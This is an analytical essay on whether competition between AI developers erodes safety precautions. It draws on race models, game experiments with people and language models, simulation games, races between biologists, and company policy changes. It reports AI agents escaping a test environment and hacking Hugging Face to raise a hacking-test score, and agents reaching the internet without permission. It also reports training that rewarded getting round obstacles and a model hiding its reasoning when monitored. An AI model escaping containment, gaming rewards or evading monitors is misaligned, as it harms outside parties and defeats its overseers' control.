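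Most of these models also assume that competitors know how a given cut in safety changes the danger. Polborn illustrates how hard this is to know with the Manhattan Project, when physicists worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided to go ahead only if the chance was below about three in a million, and the calculation gave slightly less. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real question was whether the physicists had used the right theory. Physicists did get the theory wrong for a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, which was two and a half times as powerful as predicted because the designers had treated one form of lithium as almost inert.

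No comparable calculation exists for AI. Competitors will cut more precautions than the models predict if they underestimate the danger, and fewer if they overestimate it. The formulas can show whether risk rises or falls when enmity increases or another competitor enters the race, but we have no good reason to trust the percentages they produce.

### When safety makes a better product

In Armstrong's model, every precaution slows a developer down. In practice, some do so much less than the model assumes, and a few improve the product. Training language models on human feedback, for instance, came out of alignment research and helped make chatbots pleasant to use.

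If a team's score is c − ks, where k is the speed it loses by being completely safe, dividing by k gives c/k − s, which is Armstrong's original model with µ/k in place of µ. Halving k therefore has the same effect as doubling µ. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, reducing k from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 25% to 0% when no team knows any capability, from 50% to 15% when each team knows only its own, and from 52% to 30% when capabilities are public. If safer products sell so much better that k is zero or negative, every team takes full precautions.

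Medicine comes closer to this than AI does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that patients and doctors strongly prefer drugs with proven safety, and that drug companies must pass extensive tests before selling a drug. AI companies face few such requirements, and their customers find it hard to judge how safe a model is. Customers do notice when a coding agent deletes their files, so companies have a commercial reason to prevent that. But customers can't tell from using a model whether its developer skipped a month of tests for dangerous abilities, so k stays high for such tests.

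## Experiments and past races that test the models

Mathematical models of AI races have to assume how competitors weigh a prize against a danger. Nobody can rerun the real race without competition to see how much more careful the companies would have been, so researchers have paid people to race each other in simple games, asked experts to play governments and companies, and studied scientists who compete to publish first.

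### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to play rival companies in a technology race, and 340 finished. In each round, two anonymous players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them 1.0 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Against a safe rival, it earned 2.4 points while safe development earned 1. Against an unsafe rival, it earned 2 points while safe development earned 0.6.

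The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so players don't know whether they will get another chance to catch up. Whoever is ahead at the end receives 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

The winner, but not the loser, may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who was unsafe in six rounds out of nine has a 40% chance of losing everything.

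The table gives a player's average earnings in points if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 6.8 |

At the 10% maximum, unsafe development has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the race is a stag hunt, in which safe development has the higher payoff only if the rival is also safe.

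After the first round, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time at the 10% maximum and about 56% of the time at both higher maximums. At the 90% maximum, two players who always chose unsafe development would have earned about a ninth as much as two who always chose safe development, yet people still chose unsafe development more than half the time.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's taste for gambling would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that the rival's last move mattered most. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. This is only a correlation, because each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

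The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, being a full step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That fits the prediction by Armstrong and colleagues that weaker teams take more risks. But the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the calculation left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again.

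The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to be unsafe that real companies might not have. Only the winner risked a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payments for unsafe development at no risk. When the risk was at its 90% maximum, a player could even earn more by deliberately staying half a step behind an unsafe rival. Putting all the risk on the winner might be realistic for a company ruined by its own faulty product, but an AI that escaped control would harm the company in second place too.

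Every participant was in a race, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself made anyone less careful. Tiokhin and Derex (2019) tested this in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*. They paid some players for each correct guess, while others had a competitor who could answer first. Those with a competitor gathered less information before guessing and were less accurate. Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that competition made people work harder.

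The volunteers in the AI race experiment were strangers who played once for a £2 prize, with no regulator and no reputation to protect. An AI company has far more to gain by winning and far more to lose by being careless, so the 56% figure can't be used to estimate how often companies would cut corners. The volunteers' tendency to copy their rival is more likely to carry over, because AI companies also watch and respond to each other. If it does, one company's shortcut makes the next company's more likely, and restraint could spread the same way.

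### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, then had seven AI models play the game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human figure of 56%, and three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

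People and the models differed more than their averages suggest. When Pham and colleagues sorted players by what they did in those five rounds, they found 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, whereas nearly every game by the two Claude models fitted one of two patterns, both of which began with both sides being safe. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

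Some models also reacted to the danger much more strongly than people did. Claude Opus 5 almost always acted unsafely at the 10% maximum and almost never at 90%, but GPT-5-nano was about equally careful at all three maximums.

Instructions made the largest difference. Pham and colleagues told some models that they were playing an executive with one of six attitudes to risk, from very cautious to very bold. The share of unsafe choices was 51 to 98 percentage points higher for the boldest executive than for the most cautious, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk tolerance had made almost no difference.

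It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues questioned a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time and the expected winnings 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may have done better, but being able to recite the rules does not show that a model weighs the prize against the danger.

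Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, whereas most of the mathematical models would predict a steady rise. However, the payments also changed with the number of players, so this is a poor test of those models.

None of this shows how executives behave. It would become relevant if companies let AI agents decide how long to test a product or when to release it. An agent's caution might then depend mostly on which model the company used and what goals it gave the model.

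### Role-playing the race

The simulation game Intelligence Rising is much closer to the real situation but much less controlled. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years, in which teams divide up their research effort and take a few other actions, openly or in secret. A facilitator decides the results. If a team builds an AI capable of transforming society as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did, a roll of the dice usually determines whether it is safe.

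In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The players included staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks, as well as students and people at effective altruism conferences. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

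Companies in the game typically told governments that safety was important but put most of their own research into getting ahead. Teams often stole each other's models. Players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and at least one side usually tried to break the agreement. In quite a few games the losing side attacked, as Katzke and Futerman expect a real rival might.

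According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team delayed the release of its most advanced AI over safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. Some teams did pause at an earlier stage, and those games often ended better. Teams playing China took safety at least as seriously as those playing the United States, but most players were American or European, so this is evidence of how Westerners imagine China.

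The games can show that informed people find a sequence of events plausible, but not how likely it is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, partly from memory. They had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games, and they give few counts of how often anything happened. Many of the players came from the same social circles and were already worried about AI.

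Some of the racing was also built into the rules. The designers made companies outpace governments unless the governments acted early, and they set winning conditions for each team. Teams often completed their most advanced AI on the final turn, when they had little to gain by waiting, whereas a real company that delays a release can still sell the product later.

Unlike the volunteers in the £2 race, these players dealt with each other repeatedly, could build or lose trust, and had governments that could regulate them. They still often broke their promises in secret. This is some reason to doubt that repeated contact is enough to prevent cheating, although breaking a treaty in an afternoon's game has no lasting consequences for the player.

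### Races between structural biologists

Better evidence comes from races in which people's careers are at stake. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often by passing X-rays through crystals of them. Teams compete to publish each new structure first, usually without knowing how far their rivals have got. Before publication they must deposit the structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records the date of the deposit and the quality of the work.

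Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the archive to study 20,434 newly solved structures. To measure competition, they looked for separate teams that had solved the same structure at about the same time. They measured speed by the time between collecting the data and depositing the structure, which averaged a year and a half. They measured quality in three technical ways, including the level of detail in the data.

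Some proteins are much more important than others, for instance because a drug might target them. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's importance by predicting how many citations its structure would receive, using only facts that scientists could have known beforehand. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with proteins at the 10th.

The important structures were 4 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race, an increase of 60%. Teams finished them more than two months sooner and tended to do less careful work on them. Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the worst quarter.

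Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins were just harder to solve. Allowing for the size and complexity of each molecule hardly changed the result. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to solve a wide variety of structures and share them. These groups published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they had less reason to fear coming second. The quality of their structures also fell as the proteins' importance rose, but less steeply than for other scientists. If difficulty were the whole explanation, it should have affected both kinds of group equally.

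Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition researchers expected on a project. Those who expected more competition chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks. The survey's registered plan, *Competition and Quality in Science*, also covered other experimental fields, from ecology to optics, so the pressure to rush is probably not limited to structural biology.

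Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. This usually required a new experiment, which cost about $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

This is the strongest evidence here that people in a real race take less care, but others could correct the biologists' mistakes. A company can likewise repair a chatbot that gives bad answers. If it builds an AI that humans can no longer stop, it may get no second attempt, and we don't know whether knowing this would make it more careful than the biologists were.

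Concern for their reputations did not stop the biologists from rushing, even though the archive publishes quality scores for every structure. Publishing the results of safety tests may therefore not be enough to make AI companies careful, especially if customers care more about which model is best. But a company that releases a harmful product may face lawsuits or new regulation, which are not risks for a biologist who publishes a low-quality structure. AI companies can also see when a rival releases a model and change their plans, while most of the biologists learned of a competitor only when it was too late to respond.

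### What second place costs a scientist

How hard people race should depend on what they lose by coming second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured that loss in 1,611 races from the same archive. In each race, both teams had finished their work before either structure became public, so the losing team would have published first if its rival had been a little slower.

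The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones, which still left them with 44% of the pair's total. They were nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. Losing also reduced citations to the scientists' later work by 20%, and by 34% for newcomers to the field.

Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists about a hypothetical project and compared their answers with the archive. The scientists thought the danger was much greater than the archive data indicated.

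| | Scientists' estimate | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first while the paper is under review | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after coming second | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

In the mathematical models, competitors who overestimate the prize cut too many precautions. The biologists overestimated how much they would lose by coming second, even though their field had run more than a thousand of these races. American officials similarly overestimated Soviet strength during the missile gap. AI companies have much less experience with such races, so they could easily be wrong about how much they would lose by coming second.

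But they might be overestimating or underestimating the harm of coming second. The biologists' fears were excessive because science turned out to be far from winner-take-all. The commercial race between AI companies looks similar so far, since losing first place did not ruin OpenAI. However, nobody has yet lost a race to superintelligence, and we can't infer from citation counts how bad that would be.

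An established reputation also reduced the loss from coming second. When an obscure laboratory beat a well-known one, the well-known one still got 54% of the citations. When a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, the obscure one got only 35%. If customers treat AI companies the same way, a famous company loses less by waiting a few more weeks before a release, while a new one has more reason to rush.

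*Race to the bottom*, a policy brief from SIEPR at Stanford University, reports that several journals now promise to consider a paper even if a rival has just published the same result. This reduces the penalty for coming second. One of the journals, *eLife*, explained that it knew of researchers who had rushed out studies without all the necessary controls because they feared being beaten. Journals can make this promise because they control part of the reward for a discovery. In AI, the reward for coming second depends on customers and investors, who have made no similar promise.

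## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

Hill and Stein used a public archive to measure how racing affected biologists. AI companies have no comparable archive, so outsiders have to rely on published policies, leaked emails, resignations and a few serious incidents. This evidence shows that companies cut precautions in some cases and gave up time or money for safety in others. Competition explains some of these decisions much better than the rest.

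### Companies founded to keep someone else from coming first

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then the best-known company trying to build AGI. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that probably nothing would stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men founded with several others in December 2015. OpenAI was therefore founded on a version of the first-mover argument, with Google as the rival.

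In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI warned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

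In Armstrong's model, a competitor that felt this way about its rivals would have an enmity of zero. But under the charter, OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to success. By November 2026, Anthropic had been ahead of OpenAI on Epoch's index and had better safety grades, and OpenAI was still competing with it. OpenAI could fairly reply that there is little point in standing aside for a rival a week ahead.

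Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei explains the reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic set out to show that a company could be careful and still succeed commercially.

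Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November started one. Google, which had built a capable chatbot by 2021 but had not released it widely, declared a "code red" and announced a competing product in February 2023. Anthropic released Claude in March. Competition clearly changed release dates, since Google had the technology for more than a year but announced a product only after OpenAI released one.

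Musk started xAI in 2023, also presenting it as a safer alternative. Each of these founders thought AI would be safer in their own hands, the belief behind Tan's "saviour premium", and each added a competitor to the race. We can't know whether the world would be safer if they had stayed out. Google might have waited longer to release its chatbot, or another start-up might have done what OpenAI did.

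### The race to the top

Amodei calls the alternative to a race to the bottom a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. One developer adopts a precaution and shows that it is commercially viable. Customers, employees and regulators then expect the same of other developers, and they adopt it too.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

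Other companies copied Anthropic's idea. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic (2026), reviewing its policy, reports that some competitors also adopted filters like its own against questions about biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

Anthropic was probably not the only reason other companies published safety policies. The British government had asked the leading companies to publish them before its AI summit in November 2023, so some might have done so anyway. Still, the sequence of events is consistent with a race to the top, and the laws bind companies that would never have volunteered.

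The same review explains why a race to the top might stop working. Anthropic was able to implement the safeguards it introduced in May 2025, which were mainly against misuse by people with modest resources, but it does not expect to manage the highest levels of safeguards alone. According to a RAND report it cites, security that would stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Nobody has shown that a race to the top can spread such demanding precautions, although it can easily spread simpler ones.

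### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

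The clause applies only if a rival acts first, so any use of it would be a response to competition. Its effect is harder to predict. If every company kept to the last condition, which requires it to stay more careful than its rival, no two companies could keep undercutting each other. But they could all still lower their standards to just above those of the least careful developer. OpenAI itself would judge what counts as "comparable" and "meaningfully".

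A clause like this could also encourage restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep pacing because each knows that if it cheats, the other will race. This threat works only if a company loses something when its rivals relax their safeguards. A developer that already has the weakest safeguards would lose little if OpenAI weakened its own, and might even face less criticism.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

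On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that dropped the commitment to pause. This is the clearest case of a company itself naming competition as a reason. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

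Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one of them pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, then "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to the policy, this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up the commitment because of a race it expected, before any pause had made it lose its position.

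Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic had also found its own thresholds too vague to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. A company without rivals would have had the same trouble measuring the risk, but it could have waited for the trial to end.

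The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead and no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will wait until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

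Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which the mathematical models predict the most danger. The race was close in November 2026. The commitment that applies to a clear leader resembles Armstrong's result that, when capabilities are public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

Other companies have moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, regularly asks a panel of experts to grade the leading developers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". But OpenAI had added its clause about rivals ten months earlier, so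 Anthropic can't have started the trend alone.

A looser rule doesn't always mean less care. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its full rounds of tests from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. A change in May 2025 looks more suspicious. Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards that month, and it also dropped protection against theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard it had to meet. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question came mainly from large numbers of outside users. That may be right, but the timing also fits a company lowering a requirement to meet it on schedule.

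### Days instead of months

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only a few days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities. Testers had several months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and one recalled that some dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into the tests. Eight people who knew the process told the newspaper that the change came from pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors.

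OpenAI replied that its tests had become more efficient, partly through automation. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) notes that the company's new framework relied more heavily on automated tests to speed up product development. Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a shorter test might find as much as a longer one did. But it would be less likely to find dangers that nobody had thought to include in the automated tests, such as those the GPT-4 testers found in their third month.

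Companies also release models more often now, so each may differ less from the last and need less checking. Still, an employer with no competitors would have had little reason to ask for the results within days. This is some of the better evidence that competition shortened a precaution, though it comes from anonymous sources at one company.

In the institute's 2026 survey, two companies said the longest continuous access they had given outside testers before a release was two to three weeks. OpenAI also disclosed that outside tests of its model finished only after its staff had begun using the model widely. Tests before a public release do not address the danger a model poses inside the company.

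### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked other companies. The agents were trying to get a better score on a test of their hacking skills. Their main target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Amodei says that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that a more capable group of agents with similar goals could have caused a catastrophe.

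OpenAI had missed several warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. A month earlier, a team had seen agents reach the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, which may have taught them to do it more.

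On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the incident. The newspaper saw emails in which they wrote that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to a reprint of the report in the Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that the company added no further protection.

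OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously but needs to improve faster, according to Yang (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its development.

The emails link the lack of monitoring to a release date, but a company may set release dates to please customers and investors as well as to beat a rival. Anthropic held the record on Epoch's index that June, so OpenAI did have a rival to beat. Joshua Saxe, a security executive at another company, told the newspaper that OpenAI had grown extraordinarily fast and cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its systems. That is an outsider's opinion, but independent researchers had recently found flaws that exposed OpenAI's internal messages and its users' chats.

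Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff raised security concerns even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. OpenAI was already competing with Google then, but with far less money and attention at stake than in the present race, so some of its carelessness may come from habits it formed as a small research laboratory.

Greater capability could explain much of the rest. In 2023, no model could have carried out such an attack, however careless its developer. Google, Meta and Anthropic have since disclosed that their own models escaped from tests and attacked real systems. All four companies may have moved too fast, or models may now be able to do things that even a careful company would not have foreseen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, blamed OpenAI's poor security and sloppy training but thought that other companies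 were not much better.

We cannot separate the effects of haste from those of capability without comparing these companies with one that has equally powerful models and no competitors, and no such company exists. The evidence supports at most the conclusion that capability made the incident possible and that a hurried schedule removed a chance to prevent it.

### Releases that companies delayed or cancelled

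Altman said the incident also forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Under the first-mover argument, no competitor can safely do this. OpenAI delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that Anthropic disclosed a similar incident about a week after OpenAI's, and that both companies paused some of their tests to add monitoring.

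After a short delay, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six weeks after disclosing the incident, and acknowledged that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones. Investigators often read the reasoning that a model writes down while it works, and Astra sometimes concealed its reasoning when it detected monitoring. In a letter to the company, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of putting performance and profit ahead of public safety. The letter does not show that OpenAI acted because of a competitor, but the company did release the model knowing of a specific safety drawback.

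Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and paused the training of its most advanced models, according to ifeng.com. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Altman also postponed selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But on the day the New York Times published its article, OpenAI announced products designed to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant.

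Cancelling a flagship release in a close race hurt OpenAI less than one would expect from the first-mover argument. Seven weeks later, its GPT-6.2 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index. The pause may have been too brief to matter, or OpenAI may have kept working on other parts of the model.

Anthropic delayed selling the public a model as capable as Mythos. But it was ahead of its competitors at the time, and it could keep using Mythos for its own research.

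Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its models, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But the institute reports that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use. Possible reasons include competition for government contracts and greater demand for AI from armed forces.

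Caution can also help a company sell its products, because businesses want AI agents they can rely on. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and by 2026 it had both the best safety grade and more quarterly revenue than OpenAI. Its relative caution evidently did not ruin the company, but we can't tell how much it helped, since many customers may have preferred Claude for programming.

### A resignation and two readings of it

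Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). According to Coxon, many executives express fears in private that they soften in public.

Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of his shares (*Scoop*, 2026). He gave up a good deal of money to say this, which makes him more believable than a critic who stands to profit from the criticism. But his posts are one employee's general judgement, and he doesn't identify in them any test that Anthropic skipped or danger that it hid.

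Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He still thought Anthropic was "trying its best".

Both men could be describing the same behaviour. A company that continues despite a risk this large may be trapped, as in Tan's suicide region, where each side goes ahead because it expects the other to. Or it may believe that the risk would be higher without it, which was Anthropic's reason for joining the race. It may also just want the revenue. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies have signed a statement that blames "intense competitive pressure", so the first explanation has support among people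 in a position to know, although it also reflects best on their employers.

### How much goes to safety

Figures on safety spending would help to settle these arguments, but companies publish almost none. The Future of Life Institute asked developers how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Of the five companies that returned its survey, only China's Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI listed eight teams and projects without saying how many people they employed. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, but gives no figure.

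OpenAI made the best-known promise about computing power. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how to align superintelligence and promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders left in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received close to the promised share.

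OpenAI's 20% promise applied to the stock of compute it had in July 2023. If that stock had then grown tenfold, OpenAI could have kept the promise in full with 2% of the new total.

A company's safety spending can rise while its share of the budget falls. Suppose a company spends $100 million of its $1 billion budget on safety, and two years later spends $500 million out of $10 billion. The company will point to the fivefold increase, and its critics will point to the drop from 10% of the budget to 5%. If each new model needs about the same number of tests, the total matters more. If the danger grows with the models' abilities, the share matters more, because safety research has to keep up with the rest of the company's research.

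The few figures on safety staffing differ between companies. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to 16. That same month, researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that their AGI safety team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling in total. We would need to know how quickly the rest of DeepMind grew to tell whether the team's share of staff also rose.

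Reorganisations make it harder to count safety staff and spending. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If a company spreads its safety staff among product teams, they may have more influence over each product or less time for safety, and outsiders can't tell which. It is also unclear what counts as safety work. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company can raise its reported safety spending by relabelling work it would have done anyway.

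### Grades from outside

For the July 2026 edition of the Safety Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous abilities, whistleblower protections and plans for controlling very advanced AI. "Existential safety" in the table refers mainly to those plans. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Existential safety |
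|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four got a lower grade in the later one and one got a higher grade. The institute had also added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, which could have lowered some grades even if the companies had changed nothing, so the declines are not conclusive evidence of a race to the bottom. The panel judged companies mostly by what they publish, so a developer that does careful work in private would score badly.

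The three companies with the most capable models also have the best safety grades, even though they compete hardest with each other. This would be unexpected if competition harmed safety equally everywhere, but it fits the prediction by Armstrong and colleagues that weaker teams take fewer precautions. There are also simpler explanations. Richer companies can afford more safety staff, and new laws in California and Europe have pushed the largest developers to publish their safety plans. Mistral and DeepSeek may also see less need for precautions while their models are less dangerous.

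The panel received its evidence on 3 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI's C does not take that incident into account.

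## Slowing down while others continue

OpenAI cancelled a flagship release in September 2026 and still shared first place on Epoch's index seven weeks later. Many people still conclude from the first-mover argument that slowing down alone is too risky for anyone. Whether they are right depends on who slows down and for how long. A company can hold back by itself, or build a lead and then use it for safety work. A government can impose one rule on all its developers, or agree on a limit with other governments.

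| Option | What it costs | What others must do | Time it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company holds back | Revenue, and perhaps first place | Nothing, but it achieves more if they follow | Days or weeks, on the evidence of 2026 |
| A leader spends its lead on safety | The lead | Keep to their present pace | About as long as the lead |
| One rule for a whole country | Part of the country's lead | Domestic rivals must comply, and foreign ones must be behind | Up to about a year |
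| An agreement between states | Outside inspections, and slower progress for all | Rival governments must comply and let others check | Years, perhaps decades |

The last two figures are estimates for the United States from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Most such proposals are for "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping all development.

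### One company holds back

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every developer to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no company could be confident the others would follow. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because studying the models of 2023 to learn about the dangers of later ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

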